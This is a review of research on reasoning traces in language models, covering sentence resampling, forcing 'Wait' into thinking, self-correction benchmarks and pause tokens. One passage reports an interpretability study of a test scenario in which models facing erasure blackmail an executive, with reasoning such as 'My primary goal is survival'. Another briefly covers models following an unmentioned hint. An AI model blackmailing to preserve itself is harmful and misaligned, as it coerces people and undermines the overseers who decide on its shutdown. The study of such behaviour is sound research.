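Resampling at every token becomes impractical for reasoning models, whose working can run to thousands of tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled at each sentence instead. Its texts averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences, so there were about 29 times fewer starting points. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect text for each problem.

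To score a sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. In the first group, the model was free to write a different sentence, but it often wrote much the same one again. A program measured how similar each replacement was in meaning to the original and kept only the continuations with a dissimilar one. The score, called counterfactual importance, compares the answers in the two groups:

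Importance = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over answers a

P(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a after a different sentence, and Q(a) is the share after the original. The score is zero if the two distributions are the same. With two possible answers, a sentence that raises the pass rate from 30% to 70% scores 0.34, and so does one that lowers it from 70% to 30%. A high score therefore means that the sentence changed the answers, but not necessarily for the better.

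A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories. Sentences that propose an approach ("plan generation") and sentences that express doubt or backtrack ("uncertainty management"), such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had consistently higher importance than those that calculate or recall facts. The pattern was similar in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sentences that check earlier work formed a separate category and had lower importance.

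An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives a different ranking. Calculations matter most there, because the model cannot give the result before it has done the sum. But when the model can continue freely, a calculation often follows from an earlier plan. If the text has just proposed converting a number to decimal, nearly every continuation will carry out the conversion, so deleting the first line of the conversion changes little. The plan is less predictable. Replacements for planning and uncertainty sentences differed in meaning from the original more often than replacements for calculations did.

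When Bogdan and colleagues resampled an uncertainty sentence, the model usually wrote another uncertainty sentence in its place, so the score mostly reflects the difference between one expression of doubt and another. It gives little evidence of what would happen if the model expressed no doubt. Ten problems of medium difficulty are also a small basis for general claims. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that resampling takes a lot of computation and does not isolate a sentence's direct effect on a particular later sentence.

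### "Alternatively" in a problem about bits

One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero does not count.

The model first arrived at 20 binary digits. In sentence 9 it wrote "Wait, is that always the case?" and then confirmed the mistake. Sentence 12 began "But wait" and proposed a check. The pass rate declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, through both uses of "wait". It rose sharply at sentence 13, which began "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" and proposed converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because it lies between 2^18 and 2^19.

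Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, none of which contains "alternatively". Two led to the right answer by proposing to convert the number to decimal first or to convert it step by step. The other three led to a wrong answer, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110. These examples suggest that the choice of method mattered more than the word that introduced it, although five sentences are too few to prove it.

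A sentence can also change the later text without correcting the answer. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The right answer is 90, but the model missed a 4 in the units place and got 89. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of several later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. In one of these checks, the model went back to the hundreds place, where its count was already right, and its final answer was still wrong.

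### When a deleted idea returns

Deleting a sentence may have no effect simply because the model writes the same idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling repeatedly. After deleting a sentence and generating a new continuation, the program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two are similar enough, it resamples from that point and searches again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds needed before its idea no longer reappears. The researchers then recalculated each sentence's importance using only the continuations in which its idea never reappeared.

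They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI system at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, sometimes responded with blackmail. Their reasoning included statements that look like a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival", but these disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive, had much more influence. The original importance score had shown little difference between the categories.

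The low score for survival statements is informative because a model could easily commit blackmail without writing one. The high score for plans is less surprising, since a text that never returns to the idea of a threat will rarely end in one. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from selecting continuations that went in another direction.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or an ethical concern, such as "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A model receives only the text, not a record of who wrote it, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context.

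The advantage did not clearly extend to mathematics. The researchers compared the text just before and just after each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. In mathematics problems, 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect, compared with 32.3% of the model's own. An experiment that forces "wait" into a text may therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of a "wait" that the model writes itself, depending on the task.

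Some influences build up gradually rather than acting through forks. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 texts that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the working and let the model continue. The more of the working they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The token "Wait" appeared 30% less often in working written with a hint.

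### Whether a fork involves a comparison

Forks show that an answer can depend on which token comes next. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that people usually plan a response to some degree, whereas language models may "truly decide what to say next on the fly". In their example, a person who means to say that Billy woke up in a "hotel", but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to fit, while a language model might well do so. They say that models that first write out hidden working may be an exception.

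The opening bracket in the electricity problem supports part of this. If the model's answer had already been fixed and controlled the rest of the text, a bracket should not have changed it. A fork is therefore good evidence that the final answer was not yet fixed at that point.

Resampling does not show how the model arrived at the probabilities. Two programs could each write "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. One reads the figures from a fixed table. The other works out the case for each answer, finds them almost equally strong and sets the probabilities accordingly. Resampling cannot tell them apart, because both have the same fork and the same outcome distributions. Only the second compares the options, and finding out which one a language model resembles requires evidence from its hidden states.

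The absence of a fork is just as ambiguous. A stable outcome distribution shows that the answer is predictable from the prefix, but the model may still have to work it out. A child who is good at long division gets the same result every time without knowing it in advance. The stable CoinFlip results therefore don't establish that the model "decides" its answer at the beginning, which is how Bigelow and colleagues interpret them.

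## Adding "Wait" when a model is about to stop thinking

A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace, then a token that marks the end of thinking, and then its answer. A program can replace that token with "Wait" and let the model continue. This tests the word's effect at the point where the model would otherwise have stopped thinking. Other experimenters insert the word in the middle of a solution, after an error they have planted, or prevent the model from writing it at all.

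### Budget forcing in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model perform better by thinking longer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Only about 54% of the traces were correct, but the researchers accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

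They then controlled the length of the model's thinking with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten the thinking, a program inserts the end marker once the trace reaches a limit, so the model has to answer at that point. To lengthen it, the program replaces the model's own end marker with "Wait", as many times as the experimenter chooses. In one example, the model counted the letter "r" in "raspberry", got 2 and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got 3.

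The next table shows the results for the resulting model, s1-32B. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Times "Wait" replaced the end marker | AIME 2024, out of 30 | AIME 2025, out of 30 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8 | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 92.2% | 58.6% |

The best-known result is the rise on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Testing the same problems with and without "Wait" removes part of that error, but two problems is still a very small difference. On the 2025 test, the model solved three more problems with "Wait", which makes chance a less likely explanation. Scores on the two larger sets hardly moved or rose by a few questions.

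Scores can also differ between runs that should be identical. Muennighoff and colleagues decoded greedily, but small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations sometimes changed a single token after thousands of identical ones, and the rest of the text then led to a different answer.

A week after the release, the team trained a better version, s1.1, by the same procedure and on the same questions, but with traces from the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Inserting "Wait" no longer improved the AIME results. s1.1 solved 17 of the 2024 problems and 15 of the 2025 ones with zero, one or two insertions. On GPQA Diamond, two insertions raised its score from 60.6% to 63.6%, a gain of six questions.

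### "Wait" compared with other strings

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared replacements for the end marker, each used twice. In one condition, the program removed the marker and inserted nothing, so the model had to generate a different token.

| Replacement | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, model allowed to stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker removed, nothing inserted | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
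| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The paper concludes that "Wait" generally works best, but its only advantage over "Hmm" was one more AIME problem solved. Compared with making the model continue with no added text, "Wait" led to 14 more correct answers on MATH-500 and nine more on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that a model made to continue also needs a suitable opening for the new text.

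The comparison does not show that the inserted text has to signal reconsideration, because all three strings are reflection markers and none is a neutral filler such as "Next,". Inserting nothing is a poor substitute for a neutral filler, because the end marker is the model's most likely token at that point and the second most likely token may not begin a useful continuation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

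### Cutting thinking short, and answers that oscillate

The paper's best-known graph shows accuracy rising steadily with the number of thinking tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this rise comes from the half of budget forcing that cuts thinking short. On AIME 2024, the inserted "Wait"s account only for the last few points on the right of the graph. The other points show accuracy recovering as the program interrupts the model later.

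Wu got the same kind of curve by imposing shorter and shorter limits on four models, including two that had not been fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. Some problems need longer solutions than others, so each tighter limit stops the model before it has worked out the answer to a few more of them. Such a curve shows how much a model loses when a program interrupts it, but is little evidence of how much it would gain by continuing past the point where it would normally stop.

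When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until a trace fit under a length limit, accuracy was higher for tighter limits, which is the opposite of the effect of imposing a limit. They suggest that the model mostly writes short traces when it is on the right track from the start. Difficulty therefore confounds this comparison, just as it makes answers containing "wait" look worse than they are.

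To study lengthening separately, Wu let four models finish and then appended "Wait" twice. The next table gives the averages on AIME 2024 over three runs per model, except for DeepSeek-V3, which had two usable runs.

| Model | Correct at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers changed by the first | Answers changed by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
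| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The first "Wait" clearly shifted the distribution of outcomes for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, changing 27 of its 90 answers, but the number of correct answers rose only from 14 to 15. Either most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another, or nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The strongest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, hardly changed its answers.

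Wu does not give overall rates for each direction but describes individual changes in a separate run with greedy decoding:

- In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the first "Wait" turned one right answer wrong and corrected none. The second restored that answer and corrected two others.
- In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one answer alternated between right and wrong.
- In the other two models, a few wrong answers changed, but none became right.
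- In s1-32B, the first "Wait" corrected one problem. The second corrected another but lost the first. Accuracy rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth.

A program has no way to determine when to stop appending "Wait" without the right answer. Models also often wrote a phrase such as "let's re-check this" and then repeated their earlier solution. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 gave the same response word for word 87% of the time. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that inserting one "wait" in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters made the word about 100 times as likely at later positions.

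*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but its counts contradict each other. For a 32-billion-parameter model on 60 AIME problems, it reports 31 changes from right to wrong as the budget grows from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, but 79 in the part of that range above 12,000 tokens, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These figures are therefore not reliable evidence of the balance between gains and losses.

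### Budget forcing on newer models

Two papers from late 2026 used "Wait" on newer models and found little or no benefit in mathematics. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) further trained the reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B by RL, giving no reward to answers longer than about 4,000 tokens. With room for 64,000 tokens, the trained model used an average of about 5,000 per AIME problem, compared with 27,000 for the original model, and its accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower.

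If the trained model was just stopping too early, adding "Wait" should have recovered some of that loss. To test this, Zavidnyi and colleagues discarded the model's answer, replaced the end marker with "Wait" and repeated this up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem, but its AIME accuracy did not change. Its score rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, so prompting the model to continue did not restore the longer solutions.

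Budget forcing worked much better for shortening the model's thinking than for lengthening it. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original model had usually not finished thinking, so it gave no answer. Inserting the end-of-thinking marker and asking for an answer raised its score on GPQA Diamond by 56 points.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) forced a version of Qwen3-8B to continue to an exact length by appending "Wait". With a total of 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 28.5%. With 16,000, it rose by half a point, but the model generated 11,275 extra tokens per answer. The paper also tried a short instruction to continue reasoning, inserted at 7,000 tokens in other versions of the model. In one of them, the instruction raised accuracy from 24.4% to 31.0% under the same 8,000-token limit and slightly shortened the output. Inserted text can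 therefore help without adding length, although the paper did not compare the instruction with a neutral one.

### A wider spread of answers

Small models show a clearer early gain. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly appended "Wait" to the reasoning of three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with up to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell in the other models and on the other problem sets.

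Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. In their account, extra thinking does not improve the reasoning but spreads the answers more widely, and a wider spread happens to include the right answer more often, up to a point. They illustrate this with a simple probabilistic model in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The reward follows another bell curve around the right answer, with standard deviation r, so that near misses earn something. If the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart, then:

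Average reward = [1 / √(2πV)] × exp(−d² / 2V), where V = s² + r²

As s grows, the exponential factor rises, because more answers reach the region of the right one. The first factor falls, because the answers are also spread over more places where there is nothing to gain. The average reward peaks when V = d². With r = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Spread of answers, s | Average reward if the centre is 3 away from the right answer | Average reward if the centre is on the right answer |
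|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

A moderate spread in the answers more than doubles the reward when they centre on the wrong place, but a large spread loses most of that gain. If the answers already centre on the right place, any extra spread lowers the reward.

To check whether adding "Wait" widens the spread of answers, the researchers sampled several answers after each insertion and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

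The last figure is too high to reflect the final answers alone. If 78% of the answers are correct, those answers all agree, so an entropy of 3.0 would require the other 22% to be spread over more than a thousand different wrong answers per problem. The measure probably also includes differences in how the model words its answer.

The probabilistic model explains the later decline better than the early gain. It predicts a gain only when near misses earn credit, and a mathematics test gives no credit for 11 when the answer is 10. The language model in the GSM8K experiment was also right 82% of the time before any intervention, which resembles the right-hand column, where spreading the answers can only hurt. Randomly changing its answers would have spoiled many right ones and rarely corrected the wrong ones.

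The GSM8K test has 1,320 problems, so a rise of 5 points is too large to be sampling error. The longer traces must have raised the pass rate on some problems. The model may have checked its work, finished solutions that had stopped too soon, or made a fresh attempt, and a change in entropy is not enough to determine which.

### The same tokens spent on separate attempts

Even when adding "Wait" improves accuracy, it may be a poor use of computation. Ghosal and colleagues compared adding "Wait" repeatedly with generating several independent traces and taking a majority vote, using the same total number of tokens. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 40 separate attempts by the smallest model. Voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary answer, while extending one trace to 16,000 tokens lowered it by 11.8 points.

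The comparison puts "Wait" at a disadvantage, because 16,000 tokens is far beyond the 1,100 at which it worked best. A budget of 1,100 tokens would have allowed only two or three separate attempts, and a vote among so few helps much less. The result does show that a large budget is better used for outside search, in this case a vote among separate attempts.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded the opposite, that one long trace beats voting. But they compared s1-32B with votes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from, so the difference also includes the effect of training on 1,000 reasoning traces.

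### Extra computation as a rival explanation

"Wait" could also help simply because it leads to more tokens, and more tokens mean more computation. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for every token in the prefix, and the computation for later tokens can use all of these vectors. Ten extra tokens therefore give the model ten more hidden vectors per layer to use in computing the answer, even if the tokens are meaningless.

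In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested this with a pause token that carries no information. They appended 10 or 50 copies to each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause. A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when both pretraining and fine-tuning had included pauses. It gained 18 points on a reading comprehension test, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When only fine-tuning included pauses, the results were mixed. Models at that time did not benefit from extra tokens unless they had learned to use them.

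In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a model to trigger pauses by producing a "don't know" token. An ordinary model needed three times as much training data to match it. The pausing model often paused after plural nouns such as "patients" but never after "didn", where the rest of "didn't" is almost certain. Pausing improved its predictions without any words of reconsideration such as "wait".

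Extra positions help with some calculations more than others. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny transformer to decide whether a list of digit pairs contains three pairs whose first digits and second digits each add up to a multiple of 10. For example, (0, 5), (7, 5) and (3, 0) add up to (10, 10). The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer, but its accuracy was low without them. Each dot's hidden vectors can hold the sum of two pairs, and a later layer can check for a third pair that completes it. The model learned to do this only from training examples that split the work into independent pieces like these.

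Dots cannot replace written steps when each step depends on the last. When a model writes down a result, the new token enters the first layer and every layer can build on it, but a dot carries no such result. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for an idealised transformer determining whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. With written steps, the number of tokens needed is proportional to the length of the string, while the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

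Large recent models can benefit from meaningless extra tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) made models answer without written working and put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. On systems of simple equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3, from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, and from 31% to 46% for the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 with its usual thinking switched off. The choice of tokens still mattered somewhat, as scrambling the order of the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about 10 points on another task. Placing the extra tokens before the question did not help.

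Extra computation can therefore help, but it does not explain the results of budget forcing well. "Wait" adds only a token or so, so any benefit has to come from the text that follows. If the amount of that text were decisive, all three models should have done better than they did. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy stayed at 30% when it repeated its solution after the second "Wait", 2,600 extra tokens did not raise Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score, and s1-32B did worse when the program removed the end marker and inserted nothing. These models had also already written long solutions, so a few more hidden vectors probably helped them less than they would help a model that has to answer at once.

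A direct test would replace each token a model writes after "Wait" with a dot and then ask for the answer. If accuracy rose as much as it does with the written text, the extra computation alone would explain the gain.

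## Inserting a phrase in the middle of a solution

Budget forcing adds "Wait" after a model has finished its reasoning, whether that reasoning is right or wrong. Other researchers choose a step, often one they know to be wrong, and insert a phrase right after it. They can then measure how often the phrase leads the model to fix a mistake and how often to abandon a correct step.

### The same error in a user's message and in a model's reply

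A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers that show whose turn it is. An experimenter can write a sentence into the model's turn, and the model will continue as though it had generated the sentence itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted sentence gives the answer as 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in the model's own reply.

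Tsui used three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as a sum that is off by one
- 1,313 GSM8K problems with a worked solution, into which GPT-4.1 had introduced one mistake that led to a wrong answer
- 448 harder mathematics problems with a solution in which a language model had made a genuine mistake

A model may fail to correct an error simply because it can't solve the problem. To allow for this, Tsui compared the two placements:

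Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was therefore 97% (1 − 0.019/0.652). The average blind spot across 14 open models, none using a reasoning mode, was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

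Tsui then appended a word to the error in the model's reply. The next table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's reply, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
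| Error in the model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It also brought the accuracy of ordinary models close to that of related reasoning models. Averaged over the three sets, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-14B without a reasoning trace rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, compared with 84.3% when it ran with a trace and no added word.

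These gains are far larger than those from budget forcing, partly because of the test's design. Every text in the benchmark contains an error, so reconsidering it can do little harm. The models also had little chance to correct an error if they ended their turn right after it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B corrected only 0.4% of the errors in the trivial questions, which suggests that they usually stopped there and that almost any word that kept them writing might have helped.

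To measure that effect, Tsui would have needed a neutral filler such as "Next,". Tsui instead compared "Wait" with "But" and "However", which also suggest that a correction is coming. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers was 18.5 points higher with "Wait" than with "But". All three words make the model continue, so the choice of word affected the final answer. The benchmark does not show how much of the total gain came from continuing at all.

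### Why the word might work

Tsui also compared the two placements inside the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he recorded the hidden vector at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the placements. He then subtracted a multiple of this average difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. On the GSM8K problems, this raised the Llama model's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%.

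Where the error appears in the conversation therefore affects whether the model corrects it. But appending "Wait" hardly moved the hidden vectors in this direction, so the word does not seem to work by making the model process the error as part of a user's message. Tsui suggests that it works because the model learned in pretraining to associate such words with passages that re-evaluate something, but he did not test this explanation.

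Training on examples of correction can also reduce the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned the Llama model on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them from subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76% on average. On GSM8K, its accuracy when the error was in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which slightly exaggerated the reduction in the blind spot.

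The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, and may have been unable to recognise most of the others wherever they appeared.

### How often models recover without a cue

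Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how well a model recovered from planted errors without any added cue. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, had answered correctly in several steps. A program changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In some cases the program altered a number or an arithmetic operation. In others it wrote a step that confidently stated a wrong answer, ruled out the right one or contradicted a fact.

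A second language model, acting as a judge, sorted 21,238 continuations into three groups. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Reached the right answer without mentioning the error | Pointed out the error and corrected it | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

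On GSM8K, the model nearly always recovered and rarely wrote anything that looked like a correction. A model can therefore get past an error without writing "wait" or any similar word. For example, if the solution has a 7 where the problem has a 3, the next step can use the 3.

The division between silent and explicit recovery is unreliable. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four versions of its instructions, the share classed as silent, among continuations that did not follow the error, ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed that the judge had counted too many explicit corrections under the original instructions. The share of continuations that followed the error did not depend on the instructions, and the annotators agreed with each other on every example about whether the continuation followed the error.

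Recovery depended strongly on difficulty. Numerical changes led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and in 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Even among MMLU subjects, which all use the same four-choice format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

Gemma recovered from about 96% of planted errors on GSM8K, whereas the models in Tsui's experiment recovered from only 18% on average. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of text. Jia and Mu used only questions that Gemma had already solved, and cut the text immediately after the altered step. Tsui's solutions continued from the mistake to a wrong result, so the model had to reject several steps that were consistent with one another. The rate at which models correct planted errors depends on how much of the later text builds on the error.

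Models recover less often from their own errors, at least on problems of medium difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) examined 2,017 solutions in which one of four models had made a mistake on a problem that it solved only some of the time. Of these solutions, 231 (11%) still reached the right answer.

### "Wait," compared with "Next,"

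In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that Tsui's benchmark lacks. They mainly studied where models get the word "wait", but they also tested what happens when a program inserts it after a correct step. They used OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released versions saved at many stages of training, and compared the base model with versions trained by RL.

They collected 300 partial solutions that ended in a correct step and had originally continued without revision. After each one, a program inserted one of five words or phrases, or nothing, and had the model write four continuations. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether the next three sentences revised the step. The program removed the inserted words first, so they could not directly influence the judge's decision.

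| Inserted text | Judged revisions, base model | Judged revisions, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

Taken at face value, these figures show that revision was about as likely after "Next," as with no insertion, but two to four times as likely after "Wait,". "Hold on," had as large an effect as "Wait,", which would mean that any influence came from suggesting a pause or doubt rather than from the specific word.

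But the judge was not reliable enough to support these conclusions. A panel of annotators labelled 40 of the continuations, and the judge's agreement with them was only 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what would be expected by chance. It identified 27% of the continuations that the panel considered revisions. A second automated judge also found more revisions after "Wait,", but it measured a gap of 6.2 percentage points after RL, less than half the first judge's 15.3.

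A judge that misses many revisions could still rank the words correctly if it missed them equally often after each word. But text after "Wait," may differ in style even when the model only repeats the step. This could affect the judge's decisions, and forty examples are too few to tell whether it does.

Kou and colleagues had planned a measure that did not require a judge, in which a program checked whether the continuation gave a different value for the quantity calculated in the last step. Another language model reviewed 50 of the changes the program flagged and confirmed only five. The program also missed all 19 genuine changes that this model found among the judged revisions. The program's results are therefore not evidence for or against an effect, and Kou and colleagues call the whole test inconclusive.

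Even a reliable version of this test would not show whether "Wait," changes final answers more than "Next," does, because a model can recheck a correct step and still reach the same answer. To find out, researchers would have to insert each word at the same points, including points just after an error, and compare the pass rates of the completed solutions.

### Earlier reasoning that stays in the text

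After a phrase is inserted, the prefix still contains the earlier reasoning. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models that read both images and text. They used pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then swapped in the other image, left the old reasoning in the text and added a fixed phrase prompting the model to reflect.

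The test included only pairs for which the model could answer correctly about each image when it saw that image alone, so any wrong answers were due to the old reasoning. With that reasoning present, Gemma-4-31B answered correctly about the new image 88.0% of the time, Kimi-VL-A3B 56.9%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B only 22.6%.

Fan and colleagues deleted different passages to find out which part of the text mattered. Across 16 models, deleting the sentences that described evidence from the old image raised the rate of correct answers by 43.8 points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the old final answer had little effect on the models' preference between the two answers.

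They then blocked the model's access to its old reasoning while it worked on the new image. Across five models, the average share of correct answers rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and the share that fitted the old image fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. Changing only the wording of the prompt did not reliably improve the results. In this setting, asking a model to look again did not remove the influence of what it had already written.

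This differs from an ordinary mathematical solution because the image changes after the model has reasoned about it. It still suggests why a phrase that works right after a wrong number, as in Tsui's trivial questions, may work less well after a long argument built on that number.

### Choosing where to insert the phrase

Forks occur at only a few points in a text, so the effect of a phrase may depend on where it goes. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Kim, Jeon and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of each next-token distribution. The first, P, came from a model that had read the question and its own solution so far. The second, Q, came from the same model after it had also read a correct solution. They measured the difference between the two with the following formula, which has the same form as counterfactual importance:

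D = Σ P(v) × ln [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over possible next tokens v

A high value of D means that reading the solution would substantially change the model's prediction of the next token. Kim and colleagues argue that such tokens are likely to be forks. Their argument begins with an idealised Q, the distribution of next tokens among only those texts that end correctly. If f(v) is the pass rate after token v, and F is the average pass rate before the token, then Bayes' rule gives:

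Q(v) = P(v) × f(v) / F

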